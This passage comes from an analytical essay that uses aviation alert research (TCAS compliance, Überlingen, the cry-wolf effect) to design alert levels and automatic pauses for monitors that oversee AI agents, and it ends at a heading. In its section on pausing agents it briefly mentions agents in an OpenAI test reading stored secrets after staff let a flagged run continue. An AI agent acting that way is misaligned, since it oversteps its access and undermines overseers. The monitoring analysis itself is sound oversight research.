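Reviewers may conclude that the lowest level of alert never matters. For the hypothetical monitor, 900 of the 904 lower-level alerts are false. If reviewers stopped opening them, the company would catch five bad runs a day instead of nine, the same as if it had chosen the high threshold, but its managers might believe that someone was still checking them.

The jet's crew in Washington received a lower-level alert that did not help them. Their collision-avoidance equipment can issue a traffic advisory, which tells pilots to look for another aircraft, or a higher-level resolution advisory, which orders a maneuver. The traffic advisory sounded 19 seconds before the collision, while both pilots were busy with the landing. Under the airline's manual, pilots were not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone, and the equipment does not issue resolution advisories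 close to the ground. Homendy reports that even a prompt, brief search would probably have failed, because the helicopter was hard to tell from the city lights behind it.

The crew did not discuss the advisory, but that does not prove they ignored it. Responding to it required a search that they had little time for and were unlikely to complete. The NTSB wants future traffic advisories to announce the other aircraft's direction, distance, relative height and vertical movement. A low-level alert from an AI monitor could similarly point to the exact step that looked suspicious, so that a reviewer could dismiss the alert in one minute instead of ten.

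Reviewers can also check the lowest level by sampling it. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, when the FAA silences the conflict alert in an area, reviewers examine 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have set it off. If they find an alert would have been appropriate, the FAA removes the silent area. A 20% sample of the monitor's lower level would be about 181 cases a day, or 30 hours of work at ten minutes each. Reviewers would find a true alert on most days, which is often enough to notice if the lower level began to contain more bad runs.

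A more serious worry is that false alerts at the lower level could damage trust in the upper one. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe a series of experiments on a system with eight signals. When one signal made errors, people quickly began to lose trust in the other seven, although those were perfectly reliable. If alert levels work like separate signals, a lower level that is wrong more than 99% of the time could make reviewers doubt the upper one.

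False alerts may damage trust less when they are labelled low-likelihood, because reviewers had less reason to expect them to be right. Wiczorek and Manzey found higher trust with likelihood alarms, which fits this explanation. It would apply less well to alerts graded by severity, because labelling a breach as minor doesn't tell reviewers that the alert is more likely to be false.

### Levels that creep upward

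People have stronger reasons to raise an alert's level than to lower it. If a case rated low ends in harm, investigators will ask who rated it, but nobody has to explain an unnecessary alarm that woke a colleague. Controllers hesitate to suppress alerts because they fear blame after an accident, and the same fear could affect whoever sets the levels.

The damage would build up slowly. Suppose that, after several incidents, the developer has moved 300 of the monitor's lower-level alerts to the upper level, and that these are no more likely to be true than the other lower-level alerts. The upper level grows from 105 alerts to 405 but gains only one or two true ones. Its precision falls from 4.8% to about 1.6%, which largely removes the separation between levels that made grading worthwhile.

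A limit on the number of top-level alerts would prevent this, because anyone who wanted to promote one kind of case would have to demote another. The limit should apply only to routine traffic, because in a real emergency the monitor may need to raise many alarms at once. A second safeguard could be based on the cockpit rule, which depends on whether the crew must respond immediately. That is easier to check than whether a condition is important. A developer could apply the same test to each kind of top-level alert and demote those that reviewers regularly leave until the next day.

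### The missing evidence from live operations

Allendoerfer and colleagues asked the FAA to build and test prototypes of graded alerts. More than 17 years later, the controller in Washington still had an alert that took the same form for every conflict. Cockpits have long had graded alerts, but the rule applies to every new airliner design, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar aircraft without levels. The NTSB's expectation that controllers would respond faster to graded alerts is therefore a reasonable prediction, based on laboratory work and one accident in which severity was only part of the problem.

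If the FAA changes the alert, it could introduce the new version at some towers first and compare how soon controllers with and without it speak to the pilots after each serious alert. Accidents are too rare to serve as the measure, but a tower as busy as Washington's could provide hundreds of response times.

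## The view that the gravest alerts should order an action

Even a well-graded conflict alert leaves the controller to work out a remedy. Supporters of a fourth view want to remove that step in the most serious cases. Someone with 20 seconds left may recognize the danger and still choose too weak a response, as the controller did in the 2025 Washington collision. If the alert specifies the action, the operator can act first and look for the reason afterward.

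Airline pilots already receive alerts that order an action. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) monitors nearby aircraft from the cockpit, independently of controllers, and can order the pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. This order is called a resolution advisory (RA). Another presentation to the NTSB, also titled *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), reports that certain commercial aircraft have had to carry TCAS since 1993. Radar shows what the aircraft did after an RA, so researchers can check how often pilots obey.

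### From traffic advisory to order

Eurocontrol's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by Europe's air traffic management organization, explains most of the sequence.

1. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's altitude, and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point.
2. If an aircraft may come too close, the pilots get a traffic advisory and prepare to maneuver.
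3. If the threat grows, they get a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb". They must respond within five seconds. An order to climb or descend normally calls for 1,500 feet per minute.
4. If both aircraft need an order, the two TCAS units coordinate, so that one crew climbs while the other descends.
5. TCAS reassesses the danger every second and may strengthen, weaken or reverse the order. Pilots have 2.5 seconds to respond to a changed order. After the message "Clear of conflict", they return to their assigned altitude.

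Pilots may disregard a TCAS order if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over TCAS orders. TCAS gives no orders below about 1,000 feet, partly because they would often be nuisance alerts. Wagner reports that, in simulations, lowering the limit to 300 feet in a newer system cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The NTSB has asked the FAA to study a lower limit.

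Resolution advisories are so rare that pilots have little chance to grow tired of them, unlike controllers at busy facilities. One large European short-haul airline had about one per 6,500 flight hours. The 3,800 pilots Eurocontrol surveyed recalled at least 2,048 in five years, or roughly one per pilot every nine years.

### How often pilots follow the order

The most detailed European figures come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). The study used 12 months of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. It found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could assess 1,032 of them.

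They measured compliance in two ways. The strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the order. The lenient method allows five seconds for the pilot to react and then a normal rate of acceleration, so an aircraft can pass while it is still accelerating toward the required speed.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
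|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or no response | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The large difference in the "opposite direction" row comes mostly from orders to level off, which made up 65% of the advisories. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS orders it to level off. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and slows the climb at the expected rate will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute three seconds later. The strict method counts that pilot as going the wrong way. Most of the crews behind the 34% figure were probably just slow to finish a correct maneuver, but IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the international federations of pilots and controllers, repeated the figure as a sign that many crews maneuver against the order.

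The results for climb and descend orders are harder to excuse. Even by the lenient method, pilots followed only 30% of climb orders and 34% of descend orders at eight seconds, and they did not respond to nearly a quarter of each. Extra time made little difference. Of 28 crews who had not responded to a descend order after eight seconds, 19 still had the order four seconds later. Of those 19, 16 had still done nothing, and none was following the order.

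*A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) applied an easier standard to American pilots. It covered 80,955 encounters near large US airports between 2008 and 2016, all of which began with an order to climb or descend. A pilot complied if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the order called for 1,500 feet per minute. Pilots did so in 56% of encounters, or 62% excluding approaches to parallel runways. In Europe, correct and weak responses to climb and descend orders total about 70%, so the gap in compliance between the two continents may be smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

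Pilots were less likely to follow an order that reversed their climb or descent. Away from parallel runways, they followed 47% of these orders and about 68% of the others. On parallel approaches, almost all the reversing orders told a descending crew to climb, which meant abandoning the landing, and pilots followed only 7% of them.

#### Whether disobedience is dangerous

Many of these orders were unnecessary. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. US rules also let pilots disregard an order if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it. A pilot who does so may be making the same sensible judgment as a controller who dismisses a nuisance alert.

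However, pilots also disregard orders in dangerous encounters. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million such encounters. The estimated collision risk was higher when they let the chance of a pilot responding vary with the encounter than when they used the same average for all. Pilots tended to be less likely to respond in the encounters with the highest risk.

Michalski and Drozdowski found the same pattern in real encounters where the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. After a descend order, the average vertical gap was 393 feet when the crew followed it and 250 feet when they did not respond. In one encounter where the crew did not respond to a climb order, the gap was 24 feet. The two averages come from only five and nine encounters, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but one would expect the gap to be larger when crews follow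 the order.

### Why pilots do not follow it

Radar cannot show a pilot's reasons, so Eurocontrol also surveyed pilots. They reported that about 11% of advisories were not followed, or not followed precisely. This is far below the radar figures, perhaps because pilots who climbed too slowly thought they had followed the order. Some may also have been reluctant to report breaking a rule.

| Reason for not following | Share of 131 answers |
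|---|---|
| Had the other aircraft in sight, or avoided it by sight | 45% |
| The order ended before the pilot could respond | 15% |
| Too close to the ground | 11% |
| Did not trust the system | 5% |
| The controller's instruction contradicted it | 4% |

Eurocontrol considers about 38% of the answers potentially legitimate, including those about the ground and about orders that ended too soon. It does not accept seeing the other aircraft as a reason, because in a few seconds a pilot has little chance of confirming that it is the one TCAS is warning about or of judging its path.

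Few pilots gave distrust as a reason for not following orders, which is some evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect. Earlier unnecessary orders might still have made pilots more willing to trust their eyes over the equipment. But seeing the other aircraft does not fully explain why pilots didn't follow orders, because they followed only 4 of 28 climb orders, by the strict method, above 29,000 feet, where aircraft close quickly and are harder to spot in time.

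Practice may help. Among pilots describing an advisory they had followed, 54% said their simulator training gave no warning before an advisory, compared with 42% of those describing one they had not followed. The two groups may differ in other ways, but in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) also found that a training program was effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Pilots in their tests complied fully in 68% of runs.

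### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. AINonline's *Washington Report* gives the times to the second.

One controller in Zurich was working at two displays. A communication line was down, so he was relaying messages to a nearby airport through the pilot of a third aircraft. Because of maintenance, he was using a backup radar system with no conflict alert. Forty-five seconds before the collision, when the two aircraft were about 6.5 nautical miles apart, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later he repeated the instruction and told the crew to hurry.

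TCAS ordered the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Boeing crew reported their descent 15 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not reply.

Each TCAS order was reasonable only if the other crew also obeyed. When one crew disobeyed, the other crew flew toward the danger by obeying. Eurocontrol's bulletin *Follow the RA!* (2002), published the same month, describes a less serious case. A Boeing 737 crew received a climb order but kept following a controller's instruction to descend, while a second aircraft descended as its own TCAS ordered. They passed less than a mile apart, and the second aircraft descended so far that it came into conflict with a third one below it. Eurocontrol calculated that, if the 737 had climbed as ordered, a deviation of 300 feet by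 each of the first two aircraft would have kept them 600 feet apart.

After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. IATA, the airlines' trade association, now gives the same guidance. Pilots must tell the controller if following the advisory requires them to depart from an instruction. Only five of the 131 answers in Eurocontrol's survey gave a contradictory instruction as the reason for disobeying an advisory, so this conflict now seems to be an uncommon cause, though no comparable survey shows how common it was before.

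Engineers also changed the software. The version in use from 1999 could fail to reverse its orders when two aircraft climbed or descended together within 100 feet of each other. A later version detects when one aircraft is not complying and reverses the order to the other. It does this only at least ten seconds after the first order and at least four seconds before the aircraft are closest. Designers of automatic orders should therefore plan for some people to disobey.

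### Ground-proximity warnings

A cockpit's ground-proximity warning system gives a similar order, "pull up," when the aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground. Early systems relied on a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, so they could warn too late about a steep mountain ahead. They could also raise a nuisance alert when an aircraft crossed a ridge on a safe approach. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of terrain and runways. Like the better rules for controllers' altitude warnings, the map should reduce both late warnings and nuisance alerts.

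The two flights into Guam suggest why an order may work better than a description. The cockpit alarm in 2002 got the crew to climb when the controller's warning had not. The "sink rate" alert before the 1997 crash only described the problem, and the first officer could dismiss it more easily than an order to climb. Two flights are too few to establish how often crews obey such orders.

### Autopilots that fly the order

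If pilots are slow or reluctant to respond, the autopilot can carry out the order instead. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from a European air traffic research program, proposes this because pilots' responses often don't exactly match the responses TCAS is designed for.

Airbus has built such a function. When an order arrives with the autopilot on, the aircraft immediately changes its vertical speed, then returns to the selected altitude once the conflict is over. Botargues explains in *Airbus AP/FD TCAS Mode* that if the pilot is flying by hand, bars on the display show how to fly the maneuver. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, asks in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that pilots still be able to fly the order themselves and that the automatic version handle every kind of order.

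In Eurocontrol's survey, 59% of the orders that pilots did not follow came while automation was flying the aircraft, so the function could have carried out many of them. A model-based study for the SESAR Joint Undertaking found that automatic responses within four seconds significantly improved safety at every compliance rate it assumed for other pilots.

The evidence from tests and real flights is less clear. Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic responses increased the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced percentage compliance when the order was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Such an order can look wrong because it first takes the aircraft toward the threat. Pilots may have taken over from the autopilot for that reason, though the reported results do not establish this.

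By September 2021, about a third of Airbus A330s and 31% of the A320 family were flying with the function, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. If a quarter of the A320 family had obeyed every order automatically, and pilots of the rest had followed 55% of orders, the family's overall rate would have been about 66%. But Michalski and Drozdowski found little difference between aircraft types. They used recordings from somewhat earlier, when fewer aircraft had the function, and did not analyze those aircraft separately. Their results neither confirm nor rule out a large improvement.

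### Pausing an AI agent

An AI developer can apply the same idea by having the monitor pause the agent as soon as the monitor raises one of its gravest alerts. A person then investigates and decides whether to let the agent continue. OpenAI's monitor for long runs already pauses some agents and prompts the user, and the classifier in Claude Code blocks individual actions before they run.

The main benefit of ordering an action is that it saves time. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, a pause at the July 19 alert would have come two hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets, if the security tool could have identified the agents responsible. A slow reviewer would then have delayed the test instead of giving the agents more time to act.

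A pause is less useful when the reviewer is wrong. If OpenAI's agents had been paused after the June 27 alert, the staff who let the test continue might have released them anyway. Releasing them would have required an active decision, which could have prompted more questions, but the staff would still have lacked the history that made the alert serious.

When an autopilot follows an order from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS), TCAS announces when the conflict is over, and the flight continues without anyone having to judge whether the order was right. A paused AI agent has no equivalent signal, because the suspicious plan or stolen credential is still there an hour later. Automation can make stopping the agent reliable, but a reviewer still has to decide whether to release it.

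The Überlingen collision also suggests deciding in advance who has the final say. If the user can tell the agent to carry on while the safety team investigates, the pause offers little protection. The person who releases the agent should preferably be someone other than the user waiting for the work. Where several agents share a task, the monitor may need to pause all of them, since the others could otherwise finish the harmful action or build on the first agent's unfinished work.

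### What a false stop costs

A false TCAS order usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet up or down and distracts the crew for a few minutes. Stopping an agent can be more disruptive, for example by leaving a database half converted or delaying colleagues who need the result. The monitor should therefore be able to let an agent finish or undo a step that would be dangerous to leave incomplete, much as pilots may disregard an order that would endanger the aircraft.

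The upper level of the hypothetical monitor produces 105 alerts a day, of which five are true and 100 false. Suppose that half of the bad runs would do their $100,000 of damage before a reviewer could act on an ordinary alert. Pausing every upper-level run would then prevent

5 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $250,000 of damage a day

in exchange for 100 false stops. The pause is worthwhile if a false stop costs less than $2,500. At the low threshold, with nine true alerts and 1,000 false ones, the limit falls to $450. Many interruptions would cost less than that, so this calculation seems to favor pausing agents quite freely.

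But it assumes that reviewers never release a bad run. With 20 false stops for every true one, releasing the agent could become a habit. A request to release a paused agent is much like the permission requests in Anthropic's experiment, where only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If reviewers did no better, pausing the upper level would prevent only $34,000 of damage a day, and it would be worthwhile only if each false stop cost less than $340. Trained reviewers who see fewer requests should do better than those testers, but more pauses would make their work more like the experiment.

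People may also disable a system that interrupts them too often. Michalski and Drozdowski note that pilots sometimes switch TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories, typically to avoid unwanted orders on parallel approaches. Excluding short periods and low altitudes, they found that 0.6% of 122,068 airline flights had used that mode. They attribute most of these cases to crews selecting the wrong mode, though some may have been technical faults. On another 1.4% of flights, TCAS was not working at all. AI users have avoided interruptions much more often, starting a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed.

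An automatic order therefore has to be rare, so that people do not work around it, and usually right, so that reviewers have a reason to hesitate before releasing the agent. TCAS meets the first condition better than the second. Airbus has tried to improve the second with a function that slows an aircraft's climb or descent near its assigned altitude after a traffic advisory, which prevents many unnecessary orders to level off. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* (2021) presents this function alongside the automatic response, because pilots cannot disobey an order that never has to be given. An AI monitor could similarly block one doubtful action and let the agent look for a safer route, pausing the whole run only if the agent tried to get around the block.

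## What experiments show about false alerts and response

The case for a low threshold depends on whether people keep acting on true alerts when many others are false. This is hard to settle from field records, because facilities with many false alerts also differ in other ways from those with few. In a laboratory, researchers can set the share of false alerts.

The term "cry-wolf effect" goes back to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book on false alarms. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin also apply the term to operators who disable an alarm or lower its priority. The form the effect takes matters because opening every case a minute late is a much smaller problem than leaving true cases unopened.

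In 1995, Getty and colleagues measured how long people took to respond to alarms. People mostly responded quickly even when only 39% of the alarms were true, and clearly slowed down only when the share fell to 25%, according to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). Axelsson expected security staff to tolerate fewer false alarms than this.

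### Matching the alarm's record

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied whether people responded at all to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About one person in ten answered either all the alarms or none. Most people's response rate rose and fell with the share of alarms that were true, a habit called probability matching.

Suppose 400 alarms sound, and a person who matches exactly has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones.

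| | 25% true | 50% true | 75% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Alarms answered | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| True alarms answered | 25 | 100 | 225 |
| True alarms ignored | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| False alarms answered | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| Correct decisions | 250 | 200 | 250 |

Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor way to maximize correct decisions. When 25% of 400 alarms are true, somebody who ignored them all would be right 300 times, 50 more than somebody who matches, but would miss all 100 true alarms. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people match as a compromise, because they hesitate to ignore alarms altogether.

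At very low precision, a team that matched would miss almost every true alert. The hypothetical AI monitor with the low threshold raises 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them true. A team that matched would open nine at random and find a true one about every 12 days. With the high threshold, it would open five of 105 and find a true one about every four days. The high threshold would then be the better choice, contrary to the earlier cost calculation. However, the lowest precision Bliss and colleagues tested was 25%, so these estimates extrapolate far beyond their data.

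Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of precision, from 10% to 90%, with 56 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered supplies, which required mental subtraction, while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When a red light came on, a student had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass. In every condition, the system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied precision by changing how many containers were bad.

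In the first experiment, the students could not check whether an alarm was true. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly every alarm. When half or fewer were true, the students differed in how they responded.

| Response to alarms | Students (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Ignored at least 90% | 16 |
| Answered some and ignored others | 16 |
| Answered at least 90% | 3 |

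On average, people seemed to match their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, but this average combined people who ignored the alarms with people who answered a good share of them. Those who answered some alarms usually responded at a higher rate than the share that were true. When half the alarms were true, for example, they answered 66%.

This is the clearest laboratory evidence that people stop responding, but it is weaker evidence of irrational distrust. Students earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a bad container or reworked a good one. When only 30% of alarms were true, answering every alarm would lose an average of 0.8 points per alarm, while ignoring every alarm would gain 0.8. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the supply task, which earned points. The students had practiced with the system and knew its error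 rates, so many of them may have worked out the best strategy. In air traffic control, a missed conflict can do far more harm than an unnecessary instruction, so the same reasoning would favor responding even when most alerts are false.

### Whether false alerts also reduce reliance

Meyer distinguishes compliance, the willingness to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the willingness to trust that nothing is wrong when no alert sounds. This distinction leads to the testable prediction that false alerts reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

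*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge's value left a safe range that changed every 30 seconds. The gauge was deliberately hard to read and required mental arithmetic. One group worked without help, and the other three had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure.

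Each student completed 80 scored trials, half of which contained a failure.

| Aid | True alerts | False alerts | Misses | True alerts answered | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 96% | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alerts | 40 | 32 | 0 | 93% | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 100% | 0.37 seconds |

(The response times are for true alerts, and for the corresponding failures in the group without an aid.)

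False alerts reduced compliance. Students who received them took about four times as long to answer a true alert as those with the perfect aid, and longer than those with no aid. But they still answered 93% of true alerts. The researchers think the students were checking the gauge before they responded, which would be sensible when only 56% of the aid's alerts were true. A delay of about 1.3 seconds would hardly matter to somebody reviewing a finished run.

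Misses had no measurable effect on compliance in this experiment. The group whose aid missed events answered every true alert, and just as quickly as the group with the perfect aid. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin nevertheless list the experiment among those in which misses reduced both compliance and reliance.

Students with the false-alert-prone aid controlled the target worse than those with a perfect aid or none, even before any alert sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 98 to 131 in the other two groups. This was surprising because the aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alerts had also made students less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent.

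The experiment's design allows another explanation. This group heard an alert on 72 of its 80 trials, so students could be 90% sure at the start of each trial that one was coming, and looking at the gauge early would help them prepare for it. Dixon and colleagues mention such previewing as one possible cause, along with the disruption from so many alerts and false alerts being easier to notice than misses. Reviewers would have no similar reason to look ahead if a monitor flagged 1% of runs. And if false alerts did lead them to read a few unflagged runs, that might be useful because it could reveal misses.

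#### Student pilots with more false alerts

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found that more false alerts can accompany better overall performance. Two groups of 12 student pilots did a joystick task that stood in for flying while watching a small traffic display. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an alert was meant to warn of those that would come within three miles. Per 80 aircraft, the ordinary on/off alert made ten false alerts and ten misses for the first group, and 16 false alerts and four misses for the second.

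The second group's tracking error was about 11% lower, probably because pilots who expected fewer misses spent less time watching the traffic display. The second group was also much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic. The researchers could not fully explain the size of this improvement, since the two alerting systems were about equally good at telling them apart.

According to the paper's summary, compliance fell, but the detailed results are mixed. The second group was not significantly slower to respond overall. They took about a second longer when the joystick task was easy, and there was weaker evidence of a delay with the three-level alert. With the on/off alert, the second group acted more readily on alerts and also trusted silence more. The three-level alert gave no general benefit, unlike the likelihood alarms in some other experiments.

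These results support accepting more false alerts to avoid some misses, at least when about 70% of alerts are still true. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying the results to systems with rare hazards, where a far smaller share of alerts may be true and the cry-wolf effect may be stronger.

They also seem to conflict with the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which students did worse with false alerts. Precision, which was 56% in that experiment, may explain the difference, and so may the difficulty of checking alerts. A pilot could compare an aircraft's position with a three-mile ring on the display, while the students had to read an awkward gauge and do arithmetic.

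### The 70% figure

Designers often cite a rule that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. It comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened it, and zero if the difference was not significant. They fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, and it crossed zero at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

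Reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgments that are correct:

reliability = (hits + correct silences) / all cases

Accuracy is the share of all cases an aid judges correctly, and precision is the share of its alerts that are true. The two can be similar in a laboratory, where hazards are common, but they diverge when hazards are rare. Suppose an aid catches 70% of hazards and wrongly flags 30% of harmless cases. Its accuracy is 70% however common hazards are. If half of all cases are hazards, its precision is also 70%. But if 10 of 100,000 cases are hazards, it produces seven true alerts and 29,997 false ones, a precision of about 0.02%.

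The hypothetical AI monitor has the opposite combination, with high reliability and low precision. Even with the low threshold, it judges 98,999 of 100,000 runs correctly, a reliability of 99%, but only 0.9% of its alerts are true. The studies behind the 70% rule did not test such an extreme imbalance, so they don't justify calling the monitor excellent based on its reliability, or calling it worse than useless by mistakenly applying the rule to its precision.

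The FAA faced this problem when it considered giving more controllers its conflict probe, the en route program that marks possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the synthesis to find out how accurate the probe had to be. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. The probe's measured reliability was above that range if they counted a large set of easy cases, aircraft pairs that it had correctly not marked, and below the range if they counted none.

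Rein and colleagues also found no statistically reliable link between precision and benefit. Some of their comparisons show why a single precision cutoff would be misleading. The effect size in the table is the difference in average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation, so positive numbers mean the aid helped.

| Task | Reliability | Precision | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
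| Tracking and reading the difficult gauge | 60% | 56% | −2.4 to −2.2 |
| Air traffic control, with certified controllers | 75% | 75% | +0.5 |
| Detecting a laboratory signal | 95% | 40% | +0.4 to +0.5 |
| Visual search | 75% | 23% | +1.0 to +1.8 |

In the visual search task, more than three quarters of the alerts were false, but people still did much better with the aid. The aid probably narrowed down where they had to look, as a monitor does for a reviewer with 100,000 runs.

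There is little evidence for any cutoff. Only two of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analyzed found that an aid made performance worse, and without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossover point. The same research group ran both, using similar tasks, and one was the experiment with the difficult gauge. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's judgments, but one with 60% reliability did not. This supports the claim that a poor aid may not help, but not the stronger claim that it does harm.

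### When people can check the alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran three more experiments with the simulated plant, bringing the total to four experiments and 256 participants. In the second experiment of the four, people could check the raw data behind an alarm, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller, although checking took time from their other task. In the third, checking took more effort but still reduced the effect. In the fourth, participants had an additional task and ignored more alarms.

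In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation that reviews this research, Schuler (2024) adds that even when people could check alarms, all-or-nothing responses persisted mainly where alarms were least accurate. The ability to check therefore helps most at moderate precision. An earlier review by Bliss also suggests that being able to check helps. At most 12% of people responded to all alarms or none in studies where they could check them, compared with as many as 52% in studies where they could not.

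Schuler also combined results from 22 articles on people doing two tasks at once. For each ten-point drop in precision, the share of alarms that people acted on without checking fell by about seven percentage points, and the share they checked rose by about five. The trend lines crossed near 70% precision, below which people checked alarms more often than they acted on them without checking.

This crossover is a different measure from the older rule's 70%, which concerns reliability, so neither confirms the other. The estimate for checking also rests on only three articles. But it suggests a more hopeful view of low precision, because people who stop trusting alarms may start investigating them instead of ignoring them. People who review alerts from AI monitors investigate by opening the case, and a developer would not want them to stop an agent without doing so. A fall in blind compliance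 is therefore no loss as long as they keep opening cases.

Whether students keep checking alarms depends partly on how long checking takes and how many points a wrong decision loses. Suppose that checking an alarm in the simulated plant takes as long as one supply order, worth 1.5 points, and that a wrong decision leaves the student four points worse off than a correct one. If 10% of alarms are true, ignoring one loses an average of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points, which is less than the student would earn from an order, so checking isn't worth the time. If half are true, ignoring one loses an average of two points, which is more than an order earns, so checking is worthwhile.

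For the hypothetical AI monitor, the earlier calculation favors opening every alert, even though only 0.9% are true. An individual reviewer may not think every alert is worth opening, because each one takes them effort and they seldom learn what harm resulted from the ones they skipped. If managers judge reviewers by how quickly they clear the queue, the reviewers' incentives will be closer to the students'.

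In Anthropic's experiment with coding testers, most approved a dangerous command that they could have read in seconds, which shows that the ability to check is not always enough. Almost every earlier request had been harmless, so the testers were in a similar position to the people with the least accurate alarms in the plant simulation. Refusing would also have delayed their work.

### Why controllers kept responding

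Controllers at the five en route centers showed no measurable cry-wolf effect. About 55% of their alerts were true, almost the same as the 56% in the experiment with the difficult gauge, where students became much slower. Precision alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

| Setting | Share of alerts that were true | How people could check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated plant, first experiment | 10–50% | They could not | 16 of 35 people ignored at least 90% of alarms |
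| Difficult gauge | 56% | By mental arithmetic | People answered 93% of true alerts, but slowly |
| Student pilots | About 70% | By looking at a traffic display | People responded more slowly only in some conditions |
| Five en route centers | 42–72% | On a radar display they were already watching | Researchers found no cry-wolf effect |

(The first row leaves out the students whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time.)

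The ease of checking fits this pattern well. Controllers also have an advantage over all the students, because they watch the traffic themselves and have often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounds. Even when they haven't noticed the conflict, they already know the routes, the weather and what each pilot has said, so a quick look may be enough to judge the alert.

This independent view of the hazard requires more than access to raw data. A reviewer who has to reconstruct an agent's work from the record is in a position closer to that of the students with the gauge than to that of a controller watching a familiar pair of aircraft.

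A heavy workload could remove even the controllers' advantage. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin warn that the cry-wolf effect is especially a problem when operators are too busy to judge whether a signal is reliable. Similarly, in the fourth plant experiment, an extra task made people ignore more alarms. An average across five centers could hide a drop in response during the busiest minutes, when controllers are most likely to need the alert.

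The laboratory results are limited because most participants were students in short sessions, and hazards were far more common than in real work. In the plant simulation, about one in 19 containers was bad even for the participants with the least accurate alarms. The lowest alarm precision was 10%, about 11 times the 0.9% of the hypothetical low-threshold monitor. At 0.9%, people might ignore nearly all alerts, or they might start to treat the queue as a search task and expect most cases to be harmless.

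People's past experience with an aid also affects how much they use it. Schuler describes a 2022 experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified ships with help from an aid whose reliability changed partway through. When reliability fell from 95% to 55%, people cut their use of the aid by more than they increased it when reliability rose from 55% to 95%. Reviewers may therefore not regain confidence in a noisy monitor immediately after a developer fixes it.

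### A trial that could settle the question

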